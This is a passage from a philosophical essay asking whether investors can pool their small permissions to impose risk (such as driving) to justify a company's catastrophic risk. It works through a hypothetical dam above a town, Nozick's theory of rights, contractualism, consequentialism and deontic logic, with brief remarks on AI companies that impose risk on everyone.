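He allows three exceptions. People may consent to a serious risk. In an emergency, one person's more important rights may take priority over another's less important ones. And a risk may be an inevitable part of a social practice that protects everyone it endangers from greater risks, or protects their rights better overall.

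Nobody has asked the town for its consent, and Steigleder says that the emergency exception doesn't cover permanent practices. But the last exception could justify a different dam. Suppose natural floods gave each resident a 5% chance of drowning each year, and the company's dam reduced that chance to 1%. If no safer design is available and the community supports the victims of any flood, Steigleder could probably allow the dam. But this justification would be just as good if the dam had one owner instead of a million.

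On these theories, the risks from many people's acts can add up, but their permissions do not add up in the way the pooling argument needs. Steigleder points out that one car's exhaust has no relevant effect on anyone's health, but the exhaust of many cars does. He treats the combined pollution as a serious risk that governments have to control. So many acts that are each harmless can together produce a risk that people may not impose without a special reason.

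In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) holds that people have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, however small. He doesn't think rights are absolute, so this right doesn't rule out driving. If a man needs a little medicine to save his life, he may take it from a neighbour who is away, although he infringes the neighbour's right and owes him compensation. Roughly, infringing a right is permissible when the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. For a risk, the burden is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A small good, such as the pleasure of a Sunday drive, can therefore justify imposing a tiny risk on somebody who lives by the road.

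McCarthy then imagines a man called Smith who wants to save money by dumping a noxious chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour Bloggs will bear a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each bear a 1 in a million risk. McCarthy's intuition is that if Smith may not use the pond, he may not use the river either, although each person there would bear only a tenth of Bloggs's risk. He thinks the natural explanation is that the rights of the million people combine into a stronger constraint on Smith.

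He is cautious about this, because philosophers have no complete theory of how rights combine. But if he is right, the claims that add up belong to the people in danger. There are 10,000 people below the dam, and each bears a thousand times Bloggs's risk.

The owners might reply that their benefits add up too, so a million dividends amount to a lot of good. McCarthy leaves open whether this would be enough. He mentions a possible further condition, from Judith Thomson, that at least one person must gain more than the holder of the right loses. A single share in the dam is unlikely to be worth that much to anyone. Even if benefits add up without restriction, the owners are now relying on the total good the dam does, not on their permissions to drive.

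Another of McCarthy's examples shows that equal risks needn't be equally permissible. A man who plays Russian roulette on his neighbour, using a gun with a million chambers, imposes the same risk as he would by going for his Sunday drive, and he may get the same pleasure from it. Many people would still say that only the drive is permissible, and McCarthy suggests that they are responding to the man's intentions. The dam's owners don't intend to drown anyone, so this difference doesn't count against them. But the example does mean that equal expected deaths from the dam and on the roads can't by themselves establish that both are permissible.

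McCarthy also thinks that people should normally ask for consent before infringing a right, even when the good is large enough to justify going ahead without it. They needn't ask if doing so would be too onerous, as it would be for motorists, who can't identify the people they will endanger and would have far too many to ask. The dam company knows who lives below the dam and could ask for their consent at a meeting in the town hall.

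### What nobody could reasonably reject

Under T. M. Scanlon's version of *contractualism*, an act is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. Each person can object only on her own behalf. A contractualist compares objections in pairs and doesn't add them up across people, so having a million owners gives the company no advantage.

Suppose the 100 yearly deaths from driving are spread across a million people. The strongest objection to driving then comes from someone who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, and who would usually lose the use of a car if nobody could drive. The strongest objection to the dam comes from a resident who has a 1 in 100 chance of being killed. Her risk is a hundred times as large, and she gets nothing for it. An owner could object to forbidding the dam, but she would lose the return on one share, and she can't add the losses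 of the other 999,999 owners to her own. Contractualists therefore have a straightforward reason to allow driving and forbid the dam, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

This comparison uses people's chances beforehand (*ex ante*). Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists face a dilemma. She reads Scanlon and most of his followers as judging a principle by how things actually turn out for each person (*ex post*). If everyone could see the future before choosing, somebody would see herself dying on the road and reject the principle that allows driving. Somebody would reject nearly every other useful activity for the same reason, so contractualists would end up prohibiting almost everything.

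If contractualists judge principles by people's chances beforehand, each person will prefer the principle that gives her the best prospects. When risks and benefits are evenly spread, this will be roughly the principle with the best total result. Contractualists then get the same answers as someone who simply adds up burdens and benefits, which is what they set out to avoid.

Neither side of the dilemma helps a defender of pooling much. If the victim's view of the outcome decides the matter, motorists have no permission to impose ordinary risk, so there are no permissions to pool. If chances decide it, the two approaches agree only when the risks are evenly spread. Barbara Fried acknowledges this, although she thinks uneven cases are exceptional for bodily harm. The dam is one of these exceptions, since everybody knows beforehand who lives below it. Fried would still deny that the resident's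 objection must prevail, because she thinks any workable rule will sometimes let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, replies that contractualists should judge risks by people's chances beforehand, and that they can do so without becoming utilitarians. He accepts that officials may sometimes add up costs and benefits, but only if people can generally expect to gain from the practice and nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks she herself has to bear. He admits that contractualists have to rely on moral judgment to decide which complaints are reasonable. But the resident of the town clearly has a reasonable complaint, because she has a 1% chance of dying every year for the sake of other people's dividends.

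James also makes a point about driving that counts more directly against pooling. The chance of killing someone on a single trip to the store may be too small for the driver to consider, but the same risk repeated over thousands of trips might matter to a regulator, who can see the whole pattern. So an individual driver may be justified partly because she can't manage the total risk. The company that runs the dam knows the total and can manage it, so it can't inherit that justification from its owners.

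Contractualists would find it harder to object to a dam that endangered everyone equally. Suppose all million owners live below it, and each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them all. The expected deaths are again 100, and each person's chance of dying is the same as it was on the roads. If contractualists look only at individual chances, nobody has a stronger complaint than a motorist, even though the whole population might die at once. This is probably the best argument for someone who believes, as many enthusiasts do, that advanced AI would benefit everyone it endangers. But the permission would depend on what each person at risk stood to gain, not on how many people had invested, so anyone who stood to gain nothing could still object.

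Philosophers have since proposed other ways to measure a complaint. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting it by the objective risk instead of the risk the available evidence suggests. If the dam has a hidden crack that is almost certain to give way this year, the residents have a far stronger complaint than the engineers' estimate of 1% would suggest. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that actually happen and the risks people have to live under. The residents could then complain even in years when the dam holds, which Hurd would deny. Using objective risk would help the owners if their dam is safer than anyone has reason to believe, but having more owners still wouldn't help them.

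### Adding up costs and benefits

*Consequentialism* supports the pooling argument most strongly, because on this view 100 expected deaths count the same however they are distributed. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, Barbara Fried (2012) describes the usual version for regulators, which permits a risky activity when its expected benefits to society exceed its expected costs. She calls this "the only game in town" for deciding how people may conduct useful but risky activities. She argues that its critics mostly address the separate question of who should pay for the harm afterwards.

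But a consequentialist, like Fletcher's cost-benefit judge, doesn't need the permissions. If driving is permissible, it is because of a calculation about driving, and the owners need a separate calculation about the dam. The roads might be worth 100 deaths a year because people could hardly live without them, while a dam that kills as many people to produce a little cheap electricity might not be.

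The owners would also have to consider safer versions of their project. Barbara Fried treats driving at 50 miles per hour and driving at 65 as different acts, and the same reasoning applies to a dam with and without a larger spillway. Suppose a new spillway would cut the yearly chance of a burst from 1% to 0.1%. Preventing 90 expected deaths a year is worth $450 million if we value each life at $5 million. If the spillway costs less than that, a consequentialist should say that the owners may not run the dam without it.

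Hansson doubts that we should always minimise expected deaths. Doing so works well for measures like compulsory seat belts. If these lower the expected toll in a region from 400 deaths a year to 300, about 100 people a year really will be saved, because luck evens out as it does over Thoma's hundred emergencies. Luck doesn't even out over a single rare event. Society could apply the rule to a large group of decisions, so that good luck elsewhere offsets bad luck with one dam, but Hansson points out that no group of decisions is large enough to offset a nuclear war.

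He also gives an example in which minimising expected deaths seems unfair. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman gives 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas gives 10. Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send him. If so, it can be reasonable to accept about eleven times as many expected deaths to avoid concentrating the danger on one person. The dam also concentrates danger, but without reducing expected deaths.

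Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, disputes that adding up costs and benefits is the only option. He argues that a serious injury takes away abilities people need whatever they want to do with their lives, and that few benefits improve those abilities as much. He concludes that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits, and that only some gains are important enough to justify a significant risk of devastating injury.

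Keating finds three standards of precaution in American law. Under the cost-benefit standard, the dam company can stop adding precautions when the next one would cost more than it is worth. Under the feasibility standard, it must keep reducing a significant risk until further spending would threaten the long-term future of the business. Under the safe-level standard, no significant risk of devastating injury may remain, even if that means draining the reservoir. A consequentialist would object that the stricter standards waste money that could do more good elsewhere, perhaps by saving more lives. Keating accepts that efficiency is a value, but denies that it is the only one.

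### Railways and power stations

A defender of pooling can make a better case by comparing catastrophic risk with railways and power stations instead of driving, since these also endanger people who impose no similar risk in return. A derailed train might kill a farmer in his house beside the track, but the farmer doesn't endanger the passengers by living there. Waisman, in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, observes that most of the socially beneficial activities behind modern life, including skyscrapers, prescription drugs and power plants, impose nontrivial risks of death or serious injury. People widely accept these activities, and companies often carry them on without the individual consent of everyone nearby. The defender can then ask where the companies got their permission, if not from their owners.

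This is a good objection to the view, which Cohen appears to hold, that only consent can justify a company in putting people at risk. It is also a problem for simple versions of reciprocity. But all the theories discussed so far can explain why railways are permissible without mentioning their owners.

On Charles Fried's theory, trains could be among the normal risks that people accept because they want to travel and receive goods. Hansson's example of the two factories fits even better, since the farmer may use electricity from a power station whose neighbours use the railway. McCarthy could say that the railway's large benefits outweigh a very small burden on the farmer. Steigleder would class many such technologies as serious risks, but he thinks they can be justified because they help keep people fed, housed and protected from natural dangers. A contractualist such as James would compare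 the farmer's small chance of being killed with what somebody else would lose if there were no trains. A consequentialist would weigh the total benefits against the total harms.

Changes of ownership suggest that these explanations haven't left out anything important. Suppose one shareholder buys out all the others, as she might with the dam, and runs the same trains. If the shareholders' permissions had justified the risk, she would have to close most of the line, which hardly anyone would believe. People also wouldn't think the trains became impermissible if the government bought the railway. A defender could reply that the government acts for all its citizens and so has even more permissions to draw on. But those citizens include the farmer, who has a vote, so this reply begins to look more like an appeal to the consent of those at risk.

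The size of the individual risk matters too. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for when a risk of death should concern us are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that thresholds above 1 in 10,000 are rare. He warns that these figures describe what people accept, which may differ from what they ought to accept. Still, a 1 in 100 chance of death every year is far above all of them. If a railway were that dangerous to everyone who lived beside it, its neighbours would surely want it closed, however many shareholders it had.

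Nuclear power stations are a harder case, because each neighbour's risk may be tiny while a single accident could harm very many people. Hansson says that supporters of nuclear energy emphasise how small the risks are, while opponents question whether an improbable calamity should be risked at all. A contractualist who looks only at individual chances may well side with the supporters, provided the people at risk share in the benefits. Steigleder gives catastrophic risks special moral weight and thinks it may be right to take too many precautions against them rather than too few, unless the precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe. So a defender who wants an accepted precedent for imposing a catastrophic risk would have to rely on nuclear power, which people have never agreed about.

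## Whether a group can hold permissions its members lack

The dam company wouldn't need a precedent if its owners could give it the permission it needs. The obstacle is an old rule of property law that nobody can give what he does not have. Someone who buys a stolen car doesn't become its owner, because the thief never owned it. In 1991 the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster applied the rule to managers and investors, arguing that if it would be wrong for an investor to do something himself, he can't make it right by hiring a manager to do it for him.

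Mejia (2019), in *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, agrees, but thinks Goodpaster went too far in suggesting that managers inherit every duty their investors have. An investor who grows rich ought to give something to charity, but he may choose when and to whom, and that choice is too personal to leave to a manager. Duties that allow no such choice do pass to the manager, and Mejia's main examples are the duties not to murder innocent people and not to hold anyone in slavery. A duty not to put a town in mortal danger looks more like these than like charity, although it concerns a risk of death rather than certain death.

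Mejia also proposes that managers ask what morally decent shareholders would do if they ran the business themselves and had the manager's expertise. For the dam, this means asking what an owner could rightly do with a dam, which doesn't depend on what she may do with her car.

The pooling argument seems to avoid Goodpaster's rule. On this argument, each motorist gives the company only a small permission that she really has, and the company gains permission to run a 1% risk of drowning a town by collecting a million of them. Money works like this in the best-known example from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). As Vallentyne explains in *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* (2011), a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Perhaps none of them had $250,000 to give, but he ends the season with $250,000 that is rightfully his. A defender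 of pooling has to show that permissions to impose risk add up in the same way.

### Nozick's test

Nozick defends a state with very few powers from the anarchist objection that every state violates people's rights. He imagines people without a government who hire "protective associations" to enforce their rights. He thinks an association's legitimate powers are "merely the sum of the individual rights that its members or clients transfer". No new rights arise when people combine, and each of the association's rights is "decomposable without residue" into rights that individuals already had.

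The word "sum" makes more sense here as a complete list than as an arithmetical total, the reading that seems to support pooling. If a million debtors each owe $100 to a different person, and all the creditors hire the same agency, the agency may collect $100 million altogether but no more than $100 from any one debtor. Nozick similarly describes the largest protective association as having more entitlements than anybody else, but of a kind that others also have.

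On Nozick's account, a group may still do some action C that no member may do alone, if C is identical to D and E together and the group includes people who may do D and people who may do E. He states this abstractly, but suppose one farmer owns a field beside a road, and another owns the field between it and a river. Neither may drive cattle from the road to the river alone, because he would have to trespass. Together they may, since the journey consists of crossing one field and then the other.

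Suppose the act in question is running the dam for another year. The argument starts from the owners' permissions to drive, but a million people driving does not amount to running a dam. A list of the separate jobs, such as signing contracts and opening the sluices, leaves out the part that no owner's permission covers, which is keeping a lake above the town behind a wall that might burst. If any owner had permission to do that alone, the company wouldn't need the others' permissions.

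The roads and the dam have the same number of expected deaths, but that isn't enough to meet the test, which requires C to be identical to its parts. Two things can be equal in size without being identical. If a baker and a butcher each owe $100 to different people, the debts are equal, but the baker's creditor can't collect from the butcher.

### A million ponds

To pass the test, a defender needs a project that consists of risky acts, each of which somebody is permitted to do. Running a delivery company is an example. If it runs a million vans, each as dangerous as a motorist's car, they will also kill about 100 people a year. Many people would accept this if the drivers were careful, because the company's activity is just a million people driving. So a group can sometimes have permission to impose a much larger total risk than any member imposes. But the van deaths would happen in separate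 crashes, not all at once as with the dam.

If we replace the dam with ponds, separate acts can create a correlated risk. Suppose a million people each own a small plot on the hillside above the town, and each digs a pond to water a few animals. In ordinary weather, a leaking pond only wets the grass. But about once in a hundred years, a storm bursts all the ponds together, and the water drowns the town. Suppose also that every additional hundred ponds causes one more person to drown.

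A single pond then adds 1 in 100 million to each resident's yearly chance of drowning, far below any of the thresholds Hansson reports. Across the town, it adds one ten-thousandth of an expected death, the same as a year of driving. Unlike the shareholders in the dam, each pond owner does something separate that contributes to the danger.

This is probably the best case for pooling. The first owner seems clearly permitted to dig, since one pond on an empty hillside is hardly a danger to anybody. If each of the other owners may dig too, the project passes Nozick's test.

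But suppose an engineer sends every owner a map of all the ponds and an estimate of what the next great storm will do. An owner can still truthfully say that her own pond makes almost no difference, but she can no longer say that she has no reason to think she is part of anything dangerous. She now knows that the ponds together have about an even chance of drowning the town within 70 years, and that a million people can make the same excuse about their own ponds.

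What she should do probably depends on whether the owners can act together. If she can't influence the others, filling in her own pond will do very little good, and perhaps she only has to do her share of persuading them. But if the owners have an association that decides each spring whether to refill the ponds, it can remove the danger altogether. The association can't rely on James's excuse for individual drivers because it can manage the total risk, as the dam company can.

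The permission to dig a pond therefore seems to have always depended on there not being too many other ponds. This is one example of a more general failure of permissions to combine. Nozick takes a similar view of small risks. He writes that an act may carry too small a chance of harm to worry anybody, but people may fear a large number of such acts. No one person is then responsible for the fear, and removing one act would probably not reduce it. He still thinks there is a case for prohibiting the total, but that banning every act in it would be needlessly strict, since some could continue without ill effects.

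Nozick applies the same reasoning to people who punish wrongdoers privately and are liable to punish the wrong person. If there were many of them, he argues, the probabilities would "add up to create a dangerous situation for all", and others could band together and prohibit the total. Immediately after adding up these risks, in the same paragraph, he adds up rights too, remarking that an association's powers are the sum of its members' rights.

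He is troubled by how to choose. If the town would be safe enough with half the ponds, somebody has to decide which half, and he thinks no one in a world without government has the right to do so. The owners could agree to draw lots for a limited number of rights to keep a pond, but each would do better by staying out while the others cut back. Several AI companies might be in the same position if none created an intolerable risk alone, since each could ask why it should be the one to stop. The dam's owners can't raise this difficulty, because there is only one dam to stop.

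Nozick's argument about small risks is mainly about fear, but he also thinks people may stop someone from using a very unreliable method of punishment even if it is used only once every ten years, which is too seldom to cause general alarm. So the owners of a dam that holds in 99 years out of 100 may not be exempt just because it rarely fails.

The town might not even have to pay the owners for their lost profits. Nozick thinks that people who forbid an epileptic to drive, for their own safety, should compensate him, because almost everybody drives and life without a car is hard. But he thinks neighbours can forbid a manufacturer to use an especially dangerous process and owe him nothing. By this standard, the pond owners might deserve some compensation if keeping animals is a normal part of life in the region. The dam's investors probably would not, because they can put their money into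 something else.

### What a motorist could hand over

All this assumes that one person can give another permission to endanger people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* distinguishes two kinds of right. A woman has a *liberty-right* to scratch her nose if she has no obligation not to. She has a *claim-right* against interference if others have an obligation not to interfere.

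A permission to drive is a liberty-right, which means that a careful motorist has no obligation to the people along her route to stay at home. Likewise, the company is permitted to run the dam only if it has no obligation to the residents not to run it. If it has such an obligation, the fact that a million motorists have no obligation to stay at home does not remove it.

The residents themselves could remove the company's duty to them. As Vallentyne explains, Nozick thinks that rights protect people's choices, so the holder of a right can waive it, as a boxer does when he agrees to a match. The owner of a field can likewise let a walker cross it, because the walker's duty to keep off is owed to the owner. Investors can release a company from its duties to them, such as a duty not to gamble with their savings, but not from its duties to the town.

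Rights might also give way when nobody waives them, as in McCarthy's example of the medicine. Even Nozick, who thinks rights are nearly absolute, leaves open whether people may infringe them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Someone might therefore argue that a company may run a dangerous dam, or build a dangerous AI system, to prevent a greater disaster, but that argument wouldn't depend on how many investors the company has.

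A hired driver does not get his permission to drive from his passenger. Nozick mentions that an epileptic who may not drive can use a chauffeur or taxis instead. The chauffeur may drive because he is fit to drive, and his passenger had no such permission to give him. So Goodpaster's rule needs an exception for agents who can do safely what their principals can't. Similarly, if fifty licensed motorists board a bus, its driver may not take the bends any faster or run fifty times the usual risk of killing a pedestrian, because his permission depends on his own eyesight, sobriety and care.

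A defender could say that this describes the permission too narrowly. A permission to drive a car carefully doesn't extend to dams, but a permission to impose a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for one's own benefit might. The difficulty is that almost any two acts count as the same under some description. Nozick ran into this problem when he tried to say which dangerous activities are normal. Forcing someone into a game of Russian roulette can be described as a more dangerous way of "having fun", which everyone may do, and the manufacturer's process as a more dangerous way of "earning a living". The defender therefore has to show that the broad description captures what makes driving permissible, but most theories of why people may drive refer to things it leaves out, such as what the people at risk get in return.

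A government could create a permission that fits the broad description. J. H. Dales proposed selling transferable rights to pollute in specified amounts, and a state could in principle issue rights to impose risk in the same way. The company could then buy a million of them. But under Dales's scheme an authority first has to decide the total amount of pollution, a feature Nozick regretted in a proposal he called "elegant". The company's legal permission would come from that authority, and the motorists would only be passing it on. The authority would also need a rule about where the risks may fall, since a limit on the national total wouldn't stop the company from using all its rights on the same town.

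### Using the same permission twice

Under such a scheme, a motorist who sold her right would have to stop driving. The investors in the pooling argument keep driving, so they impose 200 expected deaths a year with one set of permissions. In the Chamberlain example, each fan gives up 25 cents. If the fans had kept their quarters and Chamberlain had still received $250,000, nobody would think the money had come from them.

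Nozick comes close to this objection when he discusses who may collect compensation from a wrongdoer. A victim may authorise an agent to collect it. But if several people each collected the full amount, they would do the wrongdoer an injustice, since he owed it only once. The victim may send a second agent if the first takes a bribe or never reaches the wrongdoer, but not once somebody has collected the whole debt. So people can delegate some rights to an agent, but a right of this kind ends once the agent has successfully used it.

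Permission to drive doesn't seem to get used up that way. A woman may drive to work while her chauffeur takes the children to school in her other car, and nobody thinks she has to choose between the two trips. Driving on Monday also doesn't leave her with less permission to drive on Tuesday. A defender could use this to deny that the investors use up any permission when they drive.

If permissions never shrink with use, it is hard to see why the dam company needs permissions from a million investors. One motorist could authorise the company, then a thousand others, without reducing her permission. Pooling was supposed to make the acceptable level of danger depend on the number of investors, and it no longer would. The argument works only if permissions shrink when people use them for dams but not for driving, and there is no obvious reason for that difference.

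The investors could avoid the problem by selling their cars. That would remove 100 expected deaths a year from the roads, so the total would be no higher than before. An investor with shares in ten risky companies would also have to divide her allowance among them. This version is consistent, but probably few investors would agree to it. It would also still leave the town worse off, because the residents gain nothing when people who never drove near them stop driving.

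### Majorities and fair shares

Some powers seem to belong to groups and not to their members. A jury can convict a defendant, although no juror can do so alone. In many companies, shareholders with 51% of the votes can commit the rest to a policy they opposed. Nozick considers whether people might have a right to do something if 51% or 85% of the others agree. If they did, a group could do what no member could do alone. He simply denies that anyone's rights take this form, but a believer in majority rule might disagree.

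Even so, it matters who gets to vote. If a vote among the owners alone could permit the dam, any gang could give itself permission to do anything by holding a vote among its members. A majority of shareholders can bind the minority because everyone who bought shares accepted the voting rules, but the residents never accepted them. If the residents vote too, they have 10,000 votes against a million and will lose even if they are unanimous. Majority voting may be a fair way to decide where to build a road, but it is much less plausible that it lets the many impose a 1% yearly chance of death on the few.

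Nozick is less sure about punishment. He can't find a neat way for individuals to hold a right to punish separately, so he considers whether everyone might hold it jointly, which would make it the only right of this sort in a world without government. An association acting for almost everyone would then have the greatest entitlement to use it. This is about as close as he comes to saying that numbers confer authority. But the right would belong to everyone concerned, including the town's residents in the dam case. Punishment also falls on wrongdoers, who may have forfeited some of their protection, whereas the residents have done nothing wrong.

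Nozick looks longer at the *principle of fairness*, which he takes from H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls. Suppose some people restrict their own freedom in a just, cooperative scheme that benefits everybody. According to the principle, those who have benefited from these restrictions owe the others similar restraint, even if they never agreed to the scheme. Nozick recognises that the principle might be a counterexample to his claim that no new rights emerge when people combine.

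Nozick responds with a story about a neighbourhood whose residents find a public address system and take turns running it for a day each, with music, news and funny stories. After 138 days, the turn comes to a man who has enjoyed some of the broadcasts from his window. Nozick thinks the man has no obligation to give up his day, since he might have preferred no broadcasts at all. He also thinks that no one may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. He allows that a more careful version of the principle might escape these objections, but thinks it would be too complicated to remove the need for consent.

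The principle wouldn't help the dam's owners even if it were sound, because it could bind the residents only if they benefited from the owners' restraint, and the owners haven't restrained themselves. It would be more useful on the hillside. If most of the pond owners filled in their ponds until the rest were safe enough to keep, those who still had ponds would benefit from the others' sacrifice, and the others could demand that they take their turn going without. Nozick brings in the principle for much the same reason, to see whether a group could acquire the right to restrain people who keep taking risks after everyone else has cut back.

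## What logic and threshold cases show about combining permissions

Nozick's test is whether a group's act breaks down into acts that its members may do. Even when it does, a defender of pooling still has to infer "together they may" from "each of them may", and that inference fails logicians' standard check.

### Two lorries on a bridge

Standard deontic logic is the most studied formal system for reasoning about duties and permissions. It classifies some possible courses of events as acceptable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, an act is required if people do it in every acceptable course of events, and permitted if they do it in at least one.

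Suppose a bridge can carry ten tonnes, and Ana and Ben each drive an eight-tonne lorry. For simplicity, suppose only two courses of events are acceptable, one in which only Ana crosses and one in which only Ben crosses. Ana and Ben may each cross, because each does so in an acceptable course of events. But no acceptable course of events includes both crossings, so they may not both cross.

Requirements do combine. If Ana and Ben must each switch on their headlights, then both sets of lights are on in every acceptable course of events, so both must be on. Some logicians reject even this rule. If a man promises Jones that he will meet him and promises Smith that he won't meet Jones, he seems to have two duties, but hardly a single duty to meet Jones and not meet him. This dispute doesn't help defenders of pooling, because they need an extra rule for combining permissions.

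Adding an unrestricted rule of that kind would break the standard system. Ana is permitted to cross the bridge today and also permitted not to cross it. If permissions always combined, she would be permitted to both cross and not cross, which no one can do. Logicians could avoid this result only by saying that whenever Ana is permitted to do something, she is not permitted to refrain from it, which would turn every permission into a duty. A defender could restrict the rule to acts that can occur together, but the restricted rule would still permit Ana and Ben to drive onto the bridge together, which they shouldn't do.

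The defender has a better reply: Ana's permission was conditional, because she may cross only if Ben doesn't. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives a similar example. Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but if she cuts both, it explodes. Huemer thinks that permissions without such conditions do combine. If someone may do A whether or not she does B, and B whether or not she does A, then she may do both. He calls this principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". He states it for one person's acts, but a defender could try extending it to many people. A motorist's permission doesn't seem to depend on everybody else staying at home, so if the extension works, a million motorists may all drive.

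### The skier and the avalanche

Huemer's principle is hard to deny, but it conflicts with a natural view about small risks. The conflict appears in Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), which argues against theories that forbid some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever the consequences. In their main example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is acting on purpose. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would allow the shot if he is and forbid it otherwise.

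Because almost nothing is certain, an absolutist rule against killing innocent people forbids far too much if it covers any chance of killing one, and almost nothing if it applies only when the victim is certainly innocent. That leaves the absolutist with a threshold, under which people may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is low enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 5% and that two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different group of ten people. Each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. A rescuer may shoot either skier alone. But if she shoots both, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is over the threshold. So she has to let one group of ten die, although she would have been allowed to save either group if the other skier had not been there.

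Jackson and Smith take this as a reason to reject the threshold. That is awkward for a defender of pooling, because a threshold is also the simplest explanation of why people may drive. If driving is permissible because its risk falls below some limit, permissions to impose risk can likewise fail to combine. If the defender insists that permissions always combine, the limit has no effect, because people could exceed it by any amount in small steps.

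*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) gives an example of such steps. A man may not fire at Mary with a revolver that has bullets in four of its six chambers. He then considers firing 220 guns at her, each with one bullet in its 200 chambers. Each shot has only a 0.5% chance of killing her, but together they have a 67% chance, the same as the revolver. Nobody would think it permissible to fire them all.

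It is also unclear where the threshold should be. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how a 27% chance of breaking a promise could be perfectly all right if a 28% chance is strictly forbidden. He imagines that he has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any game, and breaking one is worse than missing any game. Once the chance that he promised reaches one half, helping is at least as likely as going to the game to meet any given standard of outcome, and more likely to meet some. So in the simplest cases Tarsney puts the threshold at 50%. A 1% chance of drowning a town is far below that, so this reasoning alone wouldn't rule out the dam, even if it had a single owner. Tarsney calls his own answer to the problem of the two skiers "intuitively imperfect".

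### Counting each person's risk separately

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the threshold, arguing that it avoids the paradox if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to his own 4% chance of being shot while innocent. No individual faces the 7.84% chance that at least one innocent skier is shot, so the rescuer may shoot both.

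Applying the threshold to each defendant separately would also explain how a society can have criminal courts. Huemer imagines a policy of convicting people only when their chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the threshold. If the threshold is 5%, that chance must be below 1 in 20,000, but a million convictions could still include nearly 50 innocent people. If the threshold applied to the total instead, almost any large system of courts would be forbidden. Juries would also have to demand stronger evidence as other juries convicted more people. Even if each juror had to count only her own verdicts, one who had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be surer than her fellow jurors next time.

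But risks to the same person still add up. As Huemer points out, two acts that each have a 4% chance of violating one man's rights can together raise his risk above a 5% threshold. This may be why the ponds on the hillside seem different from the juries. Each jury endangers a different defendant, while the million ponds all endanger the same residents, as does the dam.

For a single act that endangers everyone, this approach ignores how many people are at risk, as contractualists do when they consider only each person's chance of being harmed. If an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everybody, then everyone has an objection if 1% exceeds the threshold, and nobody does otherwise.

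Huemer thinks that ignoring numbers in this way leads to absurd results. In one of his examples, the threshold is 10%, and a soldier can end a just war in three ways, each of which would save many more people than it killed. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, who are either all civilians (a 10% chance) or all combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. Shooting the brother exceeds the threshold, but firing the missile doesn't, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed. So the soldier would have to choose the missile over shooting the brother.

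Tenenbaum makes the same point with a much smaller individual risk. A man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, but his car contains a virus that will escape if he does. It will spread around the world until it reaches and kills the one person who isn't immune at that moment. Each person's chance of being the victim is about 1 in 7 billion, but somebody will almost certainly die. Tenenbaum thinks the man obviously may not drive. If so, a company can't show that it may take a risk just by showing that the risk to each person is tiny.

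### Giving up the absolute prohibition

Huemer's solution is to treat no prohibition as absolute. Suppose the reason against killing an innocent person has a large but finite weight, *W*. A chance *p* of killing one then gives a reason of weight *p* × *W*. The reason against shooting one of the skiers has weight 0.04*W*. If saving ten lives outweighs that, then saving twenty outweighs 0.08*W*, and the rescuer may shoot both. On this view, permissions for independent acts combine without paradox.

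This is the most promising part of the debate for a defender of pooling. If the weights add up across victims, the total weight against the million motorists' driving is 100*W*, the same as the total against the dam, because their expected deaths are equal.

But then, as under consequentialism, the owners can't use the benefits of driving to justify the dam. Huemer's approach also wouldn't rule out in principle a single act that endangers everyone, but the act would have to do enough good to outweigh that danger.

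### When a series of acts is a different act

Tenenbaum thinks it is a mistake to multiply probabilities by values at all, at least for theories on which moral rules apply directly to what people intentionally do. On his view, killing someone, endangering her and exposing her to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, with different rules. In his sketch of these rules, people ought not to kill, may endanger someone's life only to secure a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks for small goods.

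The probability of harm affects what kind of act something is but doesn't determine it. Tenenbaum says he drives rather badly and shoots so badly that a passenger in his car might be in more danger than someone he fired at from ten metres away. He would still be endangering the person he shot at, and not the passenger. Like McCarthy's Russian roulette example, this counts against inferring that the dam is permissible because its risk matches that of driving.

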